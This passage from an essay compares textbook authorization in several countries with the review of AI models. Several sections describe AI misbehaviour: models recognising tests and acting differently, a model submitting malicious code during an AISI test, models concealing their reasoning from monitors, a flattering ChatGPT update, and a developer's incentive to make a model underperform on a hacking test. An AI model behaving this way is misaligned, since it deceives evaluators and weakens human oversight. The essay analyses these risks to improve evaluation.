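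Texas reviewers could at least read the resulting anthology. Reviewers of an AI model may not see how it will behave in use, because a model that has learned to produce what graders reward may act differently when no grader seems to be present.

### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a textbook, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The model need not be planning to deceive anyone. The test may look artificial, and the model may have learned to respond to artificial situations in a particular way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

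In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When AISI later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising a test, and the attack rate alone cannot show which. AISI also told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the attack rate. Either the model did not believe the statement or believing it made no difference.

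Evaluation awareness can make a model's measured failure rate too low. Suppose a model fails once in 100 ordinary uses but never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 900 of 1,000 test prompts. Testers should expect one failure, from the other 100 prompts, and would estimate the failure rate at 1 in 1,000, ten times too low. Running 10,000 similar prompts would make them more confident in the same wrong estimate.

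Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can check it for signs that the model has recognised a test. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Written reasoning that does not mention a test is therefore only weak evidence that the model has not recognised one.

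### What the defences cost

Keeping test problems secret is the simplest defence against contamination, and the American government's classified benchmark does this. But OpenAI found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could inspect them. If a secret benchmark has similar faults, only its owners can find them, and a developer with a bad score cannot tell whether the problem is in the model or the test. As a compromise, testers could keep problems secret while they are in use and publish them after retiring them. Outsiders could then check the test's quality, but only after its results had affected decisions.

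Keeping test material secret does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Textbook committees sometimes ran a readability formula on a randomly chosen passage, so publishers could not know which one would be tested. Authors and editors responded by adapting their writing so that any passage in the book would pass.

Varied tests make it harder to do well by aiming at only one of them. Polikoff's two measures ranked the textbooks in nearly opposite orders, so a publisher that had to satisfy both could not simply add more topics. China's chatbot standard similarly limits both forbidden answers and unnecessary refusals. To reduce evaluation awareness, testers can vary the settings and make them more like ordinary use. But variety also makes results harder to compare. If the tests change every year, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the models have improved or the questions have got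 easier. Too much variety also defeats the purpose, as the reviewers with 70 criteria found.

The best defence against selective submission is to make review more transparent. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting private versions on the leaderboard and preventing companies from withdrawing scores. Texas's January deadline similarly limits when publishers can withdraw textbooks.

Checks after release examine the product people actually use. Schmidt and Polikoff could study textbooks already in schools, whatever publishers had told the state reviewers. For AI models, the best evidence is in users' conversations, which are private and mostly held by the developer, so outsiders often have to accept the developer's summary.

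Florida had trouble with a similar arrangement, which required publishers to try their new books on pupils, report any faults and revise the books. The publishers ran the trials themselves and soon began using the results in their sales pitches, according to the Fordham Institute. In 2000 the state barred publishers and districts from piloting a book in the 18 months before its adoption.

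## Can review keep up with a product that changes?

A textbook stays much the same from the day an examiner reads it until the school replaces it, so slow review is tolerable. A verdict that takes two years may hold for another four or eight. AI developers release new models several times a year and alter them in between, so a slow verdict may concern a product that hardly anyone still uses. South Korea has already put AI through textbook review. Its education ministry authorized 76 AI-powered textbooks in November 2024, and parliament took away their textbook status about eight months later.

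### Why textbook review takes years

Most of the time it takes to produce a new textbook passes before an examiner reads it. Japan's education minister asked for advice on a new curriculum in November 2014 and received it in December 2016, and the ministry issued the curriculum in March 2017. Publishers then spent a year writing their primary school books, and the ministry spent another reviewing them. Choosing, printing and delivering the books took a third year, so pupils got them in 2020. In a 2025 planning paper, the ministry assumed that the next revision would take about as long, with new books in 2030.

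Much of this delay arises because each step has to wait for the one before it. Publishers need a settled curriculum before they can write a book, and schools can't order the book until it passes review. Japanese primary schools then use it for about four years, so in its last year the text is roughly six years old, apart from corrections.

Under Texas's old eight-year cycle, a publisher that finished a mathematics course just after one review closed could wait almost eight years for the next. Annual reviews have cut that wait to a year at most, but the review process still takes nearly two years.

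California stopped adopting textbooks in 2009 to save money during the recession. Its board adopted history books in 2005 and not again until 2017. Legislators passed the FAIR Education Act in 2011, but the board did not apply it to a new list until six years later.

Some of the slowness is useful. When a state keeps a book for several years, teachers can reuse the lessons they have built around it, and publishers can spread the cost of writing it over more sales.

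### Correcting approved books in Japan

A Japanese publisher can apply to correct an approved book at any time of year, but the change needs the minister's approval. According to a September 2026 draft from MEXT, the publisher must fix misprints, missing characters, information that events have made plainly wrong, and passages that would hinder learning. Updating statistics is optional.

Japanese publishers applied to correct about 40,000 places in approved textbooks in fiscal 2025, according to 春夏冬 (2026). *教科書の動画は1本3分まで、1点あたり20〜90分 検定調査審議会が第一次論点整理* describes a paper that Japan's textbook council issued on October 13, 2026. The total includes routine updates, so it is not a count of errors that the ministry's examiners missed. But the council complained that many of the corrections were misprints that publishers should have caught themselves. It wants each publisher to submit a list of the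 people who will edit and proofread a book after its approval, and hopes publishers will use AI tools to find misprints.

Japanese publishers send in corrections as they find them, so officials rarely face anything like the 4,200 Bluebonnet changes that the Texas board had to consider together. Printed copies are harder to fix because a pupil who already has the book keeps the misprint. The publisher has to publicise the correction and hope that teachers pass it on.

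Corrections can also be political, as they were after the cabinet's 2021 decision on the term "comfort women". The same process that lets publishers fix a misprint between reviews also lets a government press them to change a contested passage.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

In February 2023, South Korea's education ministry announced that schools would begin using AI textbooks in 2025, starting with mathematics, English and informatics. The software would adapt lessons to each pupil. The government wanted to be the first in the world to introduce such textbooks throughout its public schools, according to *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서* (윤, 박 and colleagues, 2023), a study for the ministry on how to review the textbooks. A fuller plan, *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (2023), followed in June.

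The study on review dates from September 2023, seven months after the ministry had set the launch year. Five of the eight people in its group on AI technology worked for the technology companies NAVER and Elice. A ministry that has always reviewed books needs help to test software, and many of the people who know how to do that work for technology firms, so the group's makeup is not evidence of industry capture.

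On November 29, 2024 the ministry announced that 76 titles from 12 applicants had passed. Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbooks Excluded from Korean Language and Technology & Home Economics* reported that a committee of experts and teachers reviewed the content and technology, and checked whether each product supported personalised learning in line with the curriculum.

On the same day, the ministry dropped plans for AI textbooks in Korean language and in technology and home economics, and delayed the social studies and science textbooks for elementary and middle schools from 2026 to 2027. The heads of the regional education offices had asked in October for the later subjects to be reconsidered, though they supported the 2025 launch.

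To show that the approach worked, the ministry cited a trial with 1,049 pupils. Their average score for using learning strategies rose from 3.55 to 3.86, and their score for self-regulation rose from 3.59 to 3.71. The trial began in September 2023, more than a year before the review ended, and used different AI teaching software. Asia Business Daily mentions no comparison group, so some of the rise may have had another cause, such as the pupils getting older.

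Schools had about three months to choose among the approved products before the school year began in March 2025. The ministry was training 150,000 teachers in the second half of 2024, but schools could not get the approved textbooks until December. The ministry planned to train them further once schools had chosen.

*South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (Choi, 2025) reports that many teachers and parents complained that the government had pushed through its AI textbook policy without enough groundwork. The ministry dropped its plan to require the textbooks in every school and let each school decide. About 30% adopted them. The government had allocated at least 533.3 billion won ($385 million) to the project in 2024 alone, and the industry estimated total investment at about 800 billion won. Several publishers sued the ministry in April 2025, blaming low adoption and policy changes for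 their losses.

On August 4, 2025, parliament narrowed the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books, excluding "learning support software using intelligent information technology". Schools could still use the products as ordinary teaching material, but most lost the funding to subscribe to them. The ministry said it would suspend the textbook review that was under way.

On July 23, 2026, a Seoul court dismissed a suit by the publishers Chunjae and YBM against the decision to make the textbooks voluntary, according to 이데일리's *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"* (2026). The court did not rule on whether the ministry had acted lawfully, and the publishers were considering an appeal. In August the same court dismissed Chunjae's separate suit over the official notice on fees for digital textbooks, as 박 (2026) reported in *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*.

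Publishers have cut developer jobs and are hiring less, according to the technology newspaper article *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026). In the first three quarters of 2026, Visang Education spent 37.3% less on research than a year earlier, and i-Scream Media spent 66% less, although sales and profits rose at both companies. Some decline was likely anyway once the firms had finished building their products. Even so, South Korean publishers now have good reason to hesitate before building anything else that depends on a ministry's approval.

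### Whether the review was at fault

The dates suggest that the review was not the main cause of the collapse. Parliament passed an earlier version of the law in 2024, before any class had used the approved textbooks, so the legislators who voted for it could not have been reacting to faults that appeared in lessons. The acting president vetoed that version. After the presidential election in June 2025, the Democratic Party held the presidency as well as parliament, and the second version became law.

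The ministry had made the textbooks voluntary before the election, and by April publishers were already suing over low adoption. The change of government therefore does not explain why most schools turned the textbooks down.

Haste is a better explanation. The ministry had about two years to work out how to review a new kind of product, let publishers build it, review it and get it into schools. Japan is allowing nearly twice as long for digital textbooks that may not contain any AI.

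| | South Korea's AI textbooks | Japan's digital textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Government commits to them | February 2023 | June 2026 |
| First review ends | November 2024 | By March 2029 |
| Time for schools to choose and prepare | About three months | About a year |
| First use in class | March 2025 | April 2030 |

There is little evidence about how well the South Korean examiners did their job. Choi reports complaints about the preparation and the policy, but no specific error that the examiners let through. That doesn't show the 76 products were good, because most schools never used them, so teachers had fewer chances to find mistakes than Texas teachers had with Bluebonnet.

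A stricter review might not have saved the project. Examiners can confirm that a mathematics programme teaches fractions correctly and runs on a school tablet, but they can't tell from the product whether a teacher in a particular school has had time to learn it, or whether parents want their children to spend more of the day on a screen. A trial in a few hundred schools might have answered both questions before the ministry committed to a national launch.

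Parliament's remedy was also crude, because it removed a whole category of product without judging any of the 76. If some of them taught well, Parliament wrongly rejected them, and any school that liked one had to find another way to pay for it.

The textbooks kept their approved status for only about five months of classroom use. That was too short to show how the ministry would have handled a publisher that wanted to replace the AI in an approved product.

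### Japan's attempt to make digital textbooks hold still

Japan's upper house passed a law on June 10, 2026 that gives digital textbooks the same status as printed ones, according to 中央社's *日本修法導入數位教科書 最快2030年度採用* (2026). Under the education ministry's timetable, publishers would write the first primary school editions in fiscal 2027 and the ministry would review them in 2028. Junior high schools would get theirs in 2031 and high schools would start in 2032. The ministry is studying the effects of the digital textbooks already in schools, but it was due to settle most of the rules during 2026, so much of that research will come too late to shape them.

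Few textbooks in Japan are likely to be entirely digital. A draft guideline from October 2026 would bar all-digital textbooks in the first four years of primary school. From the fifth year, it would allow them mainly in foreign languages and parts of the practical subjects, while Japanese and mathematics would stay mostly on paper (日本時事新聞, *「全てデジタル」の教科書、小4以下は認めず 文科省会議の素案、11月30日に案を審議*, 2026). The expert group behind the draft was due to discuss a revised version on November 30.

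The council's October paper covers how to review the digital parts, and most of its proposals would keep a textbook from changing after review. The clearest example is its treatment of links. Printed textbooks in Japan already carry codes that pupils scan to reach videos and other material online. This material is not part of the authorized book, and the codes in one textbook led to more than five hours of video.

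Under the council's proposal, the publisher would have to be able to edit and manage everything in a textbook. A textbook could no longer contain the address of an outside website or a code leading to anything outside the textbook. The publisher can't correct an error on an outside site, and the site's owner could rewrite or delete a page while pupils were using it.

Publishers would also submit their digital material as files instead of having the ministry view it on the publisher's server, where the publisher could change it during the review. Each video or recording would come with a script, because an examiner can easily miss an error when listening. The council recognised that this takes time, so publishers would get about five extra weeks to submit the digital material, and six or seven weeks after submitting their written corrections to send revised videos.

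Each video could last about three minutes, and most books were limited to a total of between 20 and 90 minutes of video, depending on the subject. The council gave teaching reasons for the limit, mainly that pupils watch passively and lose concentration. The limit also keeps the examiners' work manageable, since they can't skim a five-hour video as they might skim a chapter.

Simulations are harder to review. If a publisher can't supply one in a standard file format, the September draft would let it submit a detailed description of what pupils can learn from the program. Examiners would then judge the publisher's account of the product. They would also check only that features such as reading aloud or changing the colour of the text leave the content unchanged and suit the aims of the subject, without testing whether the features work.

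The council would allow digital content only if the publisher can reliably explain its output, and the examiners can confirm it, whatever the pupil enters. A graph that changes shape when a pupil moves a slider should qualify, because a formula determines every result. A chatbot probably would not, because neither the publisher nor the examiners can know in advance what it will write.

The council did not rule AI out. It listed five questions to settle first:

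1. Do textbooks need AI, given that teachers can use it in other materials?
2. What kinds of AI could they include?
3. How can anyone ensure that the AI is reliable and its output accurate?
4. How would AI fit the purpose of textbook authorization?
5. What standards, methods and staff would a review need?

South Korea had to answer much the same questions after setting a launch date. In Japan, some members of the council's Japanese-language panel already doubt that AI belongs in textbooks because its accuracy is currently hard to guarantee, according to comments published by MEXT.

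To keep the textbook fixed, the council would exclude freely scrollable and zoomable maps from social studies textbooks and full dictionaries from foreign-language ones. Pupils will probably use both anyway, as separate materials that the ministry has not reviewed. The five hours of video may likewise move from a code in the textbook to a link the teacher sends, in which case the ministry would have protected the textbook more than the pupils.

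Digital textbooks make corrections easier. Once the minister approved a correction to a misprint or factual error, the publisher could change the text on every pupil's device immediately. Other changes, such as new statistics, would wait for the school holidays so that a table did not change in the middle of a unit. Publishers would have to announce what they were changing and when, in a form that pupils could understand.

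An urgent fix and an optional improvement would therefore follow different timetables. It matters who classifies each change, because a contested change to a history book could reach pupils mid-term if officials classed it as an error correction.

### How fast AI changes by comparison

METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and counts a model as able to do it if it succeeds half the time. If the trend holds, the length grows over any period by this factor:

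growth = 2^(months / 3.6)

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest American review under the 2026 executive order | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Gap between annual Texas reviews | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| One Texas product, from application to classroom | 22 | 6.1 | 70 times |
| Japan's four-year cycle | 48 | 13.3 | 10,000 times |

The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast. METR found that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, and 10,000 times that would be more than a century of one person's working time. But even if the trend ended well before four years were up, a four-year cycle would be useless for AI, because a standard written at the start could be about abilities that every model had by the end of the first year.

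METR's figures also come largely from software tasks, and they measure ability rather than risk. A model that can work on a program for twice as long may be no more dangerous, or it may have just become good enough to carry out an attack that earlier models never finished. Reviewers therefore can't infer the danger from the trend and have to test for it each time.

AI review looks less quick when its length is compared with the life of the product. A Japanese publisher applies for authorization about two years before a book reaches pupils, who then use it for about four years, so the wait is about half as long as the book's useful life. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 on the market in June 2026 and launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A 30-day review is roughly a third of the time between those releases. Customers often keep using an older model after a new one appears, so review probably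 takes up a smaller share of a model's useful life. But a developer under pressure from competitors may object to losing 30 days as strongly as a publisher objects to losing a year.

Reviewers of AI can also do some of their work much faster than textbook examiners can. They can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and have a program mark the answers, whereas Japan's textbook specialists need months to read a year's submissions. Designing a good test is still slow, and so is deciding what to do about a bad result. Japan's planning paper suggests the same is true of textbooks, since revising the curriculum took longer than reviewing the books.

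### When an update needs a new review

Developers can change several parts of an AI service separately. They can change the model by training it further. They also give the model standing instructions, which they can rewrite in a few minutes. In a tutoring service, for example, these might tell the model to offer hints before answers. Developers can also add tools, such as a web browser or control of a computer.

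Any of these changes can make an earlier verdict out of date. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT overly flattering came from further training, and users saw the same model name as before. Giving a model new tools can create dangers without any further training. The flaw that American testers found in ChatGPT Agent mattered much more because the agent could operate a computer, and testers who examined only the underlying model in conversation would probably have missed it.

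Textbook authorities have several ways of deciding when to look again, and some of the newer AI rules resemble them.

| System | What prompts another look |
|---|---|
| Texas | Any revision, which needs the board's permission |
| Japan | Any correction, which needs the minister's approval, and a full review about every four years |
| Bavaria | A new edition, for which the publisher reports only the changes |
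| Brandenburg | Five years since approval, unless the publisher gets an extension |
| EU code of practice for AI | A new model with systemic risk, though one similar to a model already shown to be safe can skip outside evaluation |
| China's chatbot registration | A new public service, with a simpler procedure if it uses a registered model |

If AI developers needed permission for every change, as Texas publishers do, officials would have to approve each rewording of a model's instructions. Waiting for approval would also delay repairs. If OpenAI had to wait even a week for permission to fix the ChatGPT Agent flaw, users would have been exposed to it for longer.

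An expiry date like Brandenburg's avoids the need to define a significant change. But a developer could release a harmful update the day after its product was approved, and nobody would review it until the approval expired. A shorter approval period reduces that risk but requires more reviews of products that have hardly changed.

Bavaria's rule and the European code both focus review on what is new. This suits textbooks because an examiner can compare two editions and see which chapters the publisher rewrote. The size of a change to an AI model, however, is a poor guide to its effect, as OpenAI found when an update made its model flatter users. A developer that calls a new model "similar" to an old one therefore needs test results to support the claim, but it has an incentive to find those results convincing.

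Reviewers could base the decision on behaviour instead. They would put the same questions to the old and new versions and order a full review if the answers had become noticeably worse. The comparison has to be with the last version that passed a full review, because small changes add up. Suppose a rule let through any update that raised the rate of harmful answers by no more than 10% over the previous version. A developer that released one such update a month could triple the rate within a year without breaking the rule:

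1.1^12 ≈ 3.1

The repeated questions would also need changing from time to time, or developers would learn to train for them.

An unchanged product can need a new review when it is put to a new use. Japan's ministry failed a high school history book in March 2026 even though nearly the same text had passed for junior high schools. Similarly, testing a model as a coding assistant gives little evidence of how it will answer a frightened patient. Most of the rules in the table call for review when the product changes or on a set schedule, so they would not require one when a hospital starts using an old model for a new purpose.

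A faulty AI update is easiest to fix when the developer can simply undo it. OpenAI could return users of its flattering model to an earlier version whose behaviour it already knew, while Texas has to print and ship new Bluebonnet books. Because a model is easier to withdraw, a false pass does less harm for AI than for textbooks, provided that someone notices the fault quickly and the developer still controls the model. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download can't recall the copies.

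## Do approved textbooks teach better?

Review costs money and delays books, so it should benefit pupils. Part of the benefit is that pupils read fewer errors, such as the claim that the Confederacy had 12 states, which is worth something even if test scores don't change. But states also offer their lists as guides to quality. The lists can be good guides only if pupils learn noticeably more from some textbooks than from others, and if state reviewers can tell which ones those are. There is much more research on whether textbooks differ than on whether reviewers pick the better ones.

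### How much the choice of book matters

Researchers measure the effect of a textbook in standard deviations of pupils' test scores. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

The largest effects come from an experiment by Agodini and colleagues (2010), who randomly assigned one of four mathematics courses to each of 111 schools in 10 states. Second-grade classes using Saxon Math scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those using a course from Scott Foresman–Addison Wesley. That is about twice the usual gap between the pupils of an experienced teacher and those of a novice, according to *Learning by the Book* (Blazar, Heller and colleagues, 2019).

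*Mathematics Curriculum Effects on Student Achievement in California* (Koedel, Li and colleagues) compares the state's four most popular elementary mathematics books. Schools had chosen the books themselves, so the researchers matched schools with similar pupils and earlier scores, then followed them for four years after they switched books in 2008 or 2009. Two of the researchers summarised the results for Brookings (2017), a Washington research institute. Across 1,878 schools, pupils using Houghton Mifflin's *California Math* scored higher than those using the other three books, by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations in third grade and by up to 0.10 in fifth.

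The researchers found no sign that better-run schools had simply preferred *California Math*. Pupils at the schools that chose it were not ahead before the switch, and they did not pull ahead in English afterward. The books cost about the same, so schools could have had the gain for almost no extra money. But Education Week pointed out that by the time the results appeared, California schools could no longer buy *California Math*.

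Blazar and colleagues studied more than 6,000 schools in California and five other states between 2014 and 2017. They compared the yearly progress of fourth and fifth graders who used different mathematics books, adjusting for the pupils' earlier scores and backgrounds. In the five other states combined, they estimated no difference between the books' effects. In California the books did differ, but one near the very top would have raised scores by only 0.054 standard deviations more than an average one. No book did well everywhere. An old edition of *Everyday Mathematics* ranked first in California but slightly below the comparison book in the other states.

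### Why the studies disagree

The results of the two California studies are closer than they look, since 0.054 is within the range that Koedel and colleagues found. The experiment is harder to reconcile with the six-state study. Only 2.5% of districts were willing to let researchers assign their textbooks, and those districts may have been unusually unhappy with the books they had. A quarter of the schools had used Saxon Math the year before, so familiarity may explain some of its success. In a study of Indiana schools, Saxon was among the weaker books.

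The experiment also involved younger children and textbooks that predated the Common Core. Once most states shared a set of standards, publishers wrote to those standards, and their books may have become more alike. In California, the older editions differed more from one another than the newer ones did, though this could be due to chance.

Blazar and colleagues raise a problem with how Koedel's team singled out *California Math*. The team had planned to compare the four books in pairs, but the samples were too small and some pairs matched badly. It instead compared the book that looked best with the other three combined. A book can look best partly through luck, as the best of 27 versions of an AI model can, and retesting the book on the same schools doesn't remove that luck.

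The six-state study has the opposite weakness, because it could have missed small differences between books. Its simulations suggest it would probably have detected a book that was 0.05 standard deviations better than the rest and had more than 5% of the market, but would probably have missed one that was 0.03 better. The study therefore shows that large differences were unlikely, but it doesn't show that the books were equally good.

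The way teachers use textbooks may also hide differences between them. In the six states, 93% of teachers used the official book in more than half their lessons, but only 7% used nothing else. The average teacher had received about one day of training in the book that year. But the books' results did not differ more in schools where teachers relied on them heavily or had more training, as they should have if this were the whole explanation. Even the better-trained teachers had typically had only six days of training in their whole careers, so the study can't show what substantial training would do.

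Later studies are mixed:

- Savage (2021) reports the first study of social studies textbooks and achievement, which found no effect large enough to matter in practice.
- Mathematica's *The Effects of Adopting Eureka Math or Into Math on Student Achievement* (2024) found that switching to either course raised pupils' grades in mathematics but had no detectable effect on their standardised test scores.
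- WestEd's *Impact of the Illustrative Math Curriculum on Math Achievement* (2025) followed 71 Massachusetts middle schools. Those that adopted the course before the pandemic were ahead of similar schools by the third year. Those that adopted it later did no better than schools using other well-regarded courses.

The delay in Massachusetts fits the six-state study, where books in California differed in effect only in schools that had used them for at least two years. A good book may take time to help. If so, a district that pilots one for a term will learn little about its effect.

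The choice of textbook probably matters in elementary mathematics, but usually by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. A gain that small is still worth having when it costs nothing, but a reviewer would need very good judgement to spot it by reading the books.

### Comparing states

In 2004 the Fordham Institute tried to judge state textbook adoption by its results, and reported that the vast majority of the 21 adoption states were in the bottom half of the country on national reading and mathematics tests.

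This is weak evidence because adoption began in the former Confederate states, which have long been poorer than most of the country, and poorer states tend to have lower scores whatever books they use. Suppose that adoption makes no difference, and that poorer states average 230 points on a test and richer ones 240. If 16 of the 21 adoption states and 9 of the 29 open states are poorer, the adoption states average about 232 and the open states about 237. Adoption states then trail by nearly five points only because more of them are poorer. The institute had better support for its claim that nobody had shown adoption to help.

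A better method is to follow a state that changes its rules and a similar one that doesn't. Indiana, which ended most of its reviews in 2011, is a candidate, but the recession and the Common Core affected schools at about the same time, which makes the effect of the change hard to isolate. Berlin would be even harder to study because, after it abolished authorization, its schools could still buy books that publishers had written to pass review in other German states.

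Researchers would also need to know which books the schools used. Blazar and colleagues knew of only six American states that regularly collected this information, and in Indiana and Florida it came from the adoption system. A state that abolishes adoption may therefore lose the data it needs to judge whether doing so was a mistake. Even where the law requires reporting, the data can be very poor. Koedel's team paid students for two years to copy textbook titles from the published reports of about 7,600 California schools, and found one popular book listed under 142 different names.

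### Whether good ratings go with more learning

The most direct test of state review would compare pupils using approved books with similar pupils using rejected ones. The California studies come close, but they compare individual books with one another. Koedel's team studied four books, all California editions from the state's 2008 adoption cycle, so a district that trusted the state's list would have had no reason to prefer the one that worked best.

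There is a little evidence on EdReports' ratings. In early versions of their analysis, Blazar and colleagues found that pupils whose schools used a highly rated mathematics book gained an extra 0.02 standard deviations, but the result appeared in only some of their statistical models. Their estimates of individual books' effects also do not follow the ratings.

| Common Core edition | EdReports' view of its match to the standards | Yearly progress compared with *enVision*, in standard deviations |
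|---|---|---|
| *My Math* | Closest | +0.019 |
| *Bridges in Mathematics* | Closest | +0.010 |
| *Engage NY/Eureka* | Closest | −0.003 |
| *Ready Common Core* | Closest | −0.020 |
| *Math Expressions* | Slightly less close | +0.039 |
| *Go Math* | Slightly less close | +0.001 |

Only the figure for *Math Expressions* is clearly different from zero, so the table doesn't show that higher ratings go with lower test scores. It suggests that the ratings do little to predict scores among books that are already fairly close to the standards.

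EdReports has denied its top rating three times to a reading course with good evidence behind it. *When schools buy new reading programs, they look to EdReports* (Peak, 2025) describes the course, Bookworms, which several peer-reviewed studies had found to raise achievement. In one of them, pupils were about five months ahead by the end of fifth grade. In its second review, EdReports used the same scoring sheet as in the first but took off points where Bookworms had previously done well. The publisher spent $455,000 trying to get the top rating, and the third score was the lowest.

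EdReports gave top ratings to two courses that told children to guess words from pictures or context, a method that research has found ineffective. The organisation that published Peak's investigation had also made a podcast campaigning against such methods, so it was looking for these cases. The cases still matter because some states require courses to have a good rating. EdReports had for years declined to review Success for All, a programme with strong results in randomised trials, and Kentucky's rules threatened to push it out.

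Timothy Shanahan, a reading researcher, told Peak that checking a course against the standards is reasonable when nobody has measured its effects, but that he saw little sense in trusting that check over an actual measurement. EdReports' chief executive replied that many courses have hardly any research on their effects. EdReports has since changed its scoring to fail courses that teach guessing, but it has no plans to revise its old reviews.

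EdReports (2026) asks why achievement has not risen more now that highly rated materials are much easier to get. Part of its answer is that better materials are not enough by themselves. That is probably true, but the organisation has an obvious interest in this explanation, and the results would be just as disappointing if its ratings did not identify the most effective books.

### How districts use the list

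A state list can affect learning only if districts pay attention to it. Polikoff, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *The Formalized Processes Districts Use to Evaluate Mathematics Textbooks*, interviewed the people who chose textbooks in 34 California districts. Most of the districts they approached did not take part, so the sample may overrepresent districts that were happy to describe their process.

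California's list is advisory, but most districts still bought from it. They first narrowed the list to two or three books, using easily seen features such as support for English learners. Committees made up mostly of teachers then compared the remaining books, sometimes after trying them in class, and usually chose one by vote. No school board overruled a committee's choice, though some teachers voted for the most familiar book even where district leaders thought another was better.

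Five leaders thought the state's standard was too low. One, who had taken part in the state's review, described it as "more like a checklist". Only five of the 34 districts considered EdReports' reviews, and none knew of or used any evidence about how books affected achievement. They had little chance to use the *California Math* result, which came out near the end of the interviews.

The list therefore influences choices mostly as a filter. Schools are unlikely to consider a good book that the state leaves off, but they may choose a weak one on the list because teachers already know it. The list has since become less selective. *Curriculum Policy for California Schools* (Polikoff, Beberman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California approved 64 sets of mathematics materials in 2025, 11 years after its previous list, and that the state still has no usable data on what schools do with them.

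California has had clearer success with training teachers. Two grant programmes that paid for coaching and professional development in early reading raised pupils' scores without depending on the state to choose the right textbook. In one of them, the gains grew in the second year.

### Whether AI evaluations predict anything

For AI, the equivalent question is whether models that test well before release also behave well afterwards. Standard tests are unreliable guides, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's flattering update is an example, but we can't tell from one failure how often good results are misleading. That would require comparing many releases, including those that went well.

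The comparison would need a prediction made before release, such as an expected rate of harmful answers in ordinary use. Reviewers who had not seen the prediction could then measure the actual rate in a random sample of conversations. They would also need to know how much people used each model. If one model caused 200 reported harms in 100 million conversations and another caused 50 in 10 million, the second has fewer reports in total but two and a half times as many per conversation.

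Even with good data, two problems could make a useful test look useless. First, if developers hold back models with bad results, the models on the market will all have similar scores, and their later behaviour will differ mostly for other reasons. Textbook researchers have the same problem when states keep rejected books out of schools. Second, if a test exposes a flaw and the developer fixes it, the model may then behave well. An analyst could mistake this for a wrong prediction, so the records have to show which version the testers examined and which one the developer released.

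The worst harms are also too rare to study this way. A handful of AI-assisted attacks is too few to estimate how well a test predicts them, and the developer may never learn that its model was involved. Researchers would have to rely on lesser events, such as failed attempts, and assume that the models prone to these are also prone to the worst harms.

AI should be easier to study than textbooks in one respect. A developer can give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else, which is the kind of experiment that nearly all school districts refused. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Switching to Eureka Math raised pupils' grades without detectably changing their test scores, and OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering model. A better trial would have checked whether users who asked the model about their medication stopped taking it.

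## Which features of textbook review would work for AI, and which would fail?

Textbook review combines many practices, and a government could use some of them for AI without the others. Each depends on facts about books and schools that may not hold for AI models. People who write about AI review rarely discuss textbooks, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from the records of textbook review and AI review.

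| Feature | What it depends on | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria published in advance | Producers can't pass just by knowing them | Mostly, if the test questions stay secret |
| Written reasons and a chance to revise | Reviewers can identify the fault, and there is time to fix it | Yes, with a fresh test afterward |
| Appeal to a court | A clear standard, a record and time | Partly |
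| Separate standard-setter, examiner, decider and buyer | Enough qualified people without ties to the producer | Not yet |
| Several approved products | A bad product harms only its users | For style and teaching, but not for weapons |
| Producer pays for errors | Someone can identify the error and its cost | In contracts, but rarely for harm to strangers |
| Duty to correct after approval | The producer controls the copies | Only for models the developer hosts |
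| Reading the whole product | The product is finite | No |
| Approving a fixed edition | The product stays the same | No |
| Enforcement through a public buyer | The state pays for most copies | No |
| Review by one territory | The product and its effects stay there | No |
| Review just before release | An unreleased product harms nobody | No |

### Features that could carry over

When reviewers publish their criteria in advance, honest producers can avoid a refusal and outsiders can check whether the reviewers followed their own rules. Texas's board votes on its scoring sheets before publishers apply. Seeing the sheets early gives publishers little opportunity to cheat, because a publisher that knows its book must cover fractions still has to explain them.

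AI reviewers could do the same if they published their criteria and kept the questions secret, as exam boards do when they publish a syllabus but not the exam. A government could announce that it will test whether a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the practice network secret. Under the American framework, the criteria are secret as well as the questions. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national-security risks, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said officials had not clearly defined either term. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute accepts that some details of the tests must stay classified, but sees no reason to hide the definitions as well (*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust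 and Innovation*, 2026).

Publishing the threshold is riskier. Textbook publishers want a high score, but a high score on the government's hacking test brings scrutiny, so a developer has a reason to make its model look weaker than it is. Testers would need access to the model without its safeguards, and enough time to draw out its best performance.

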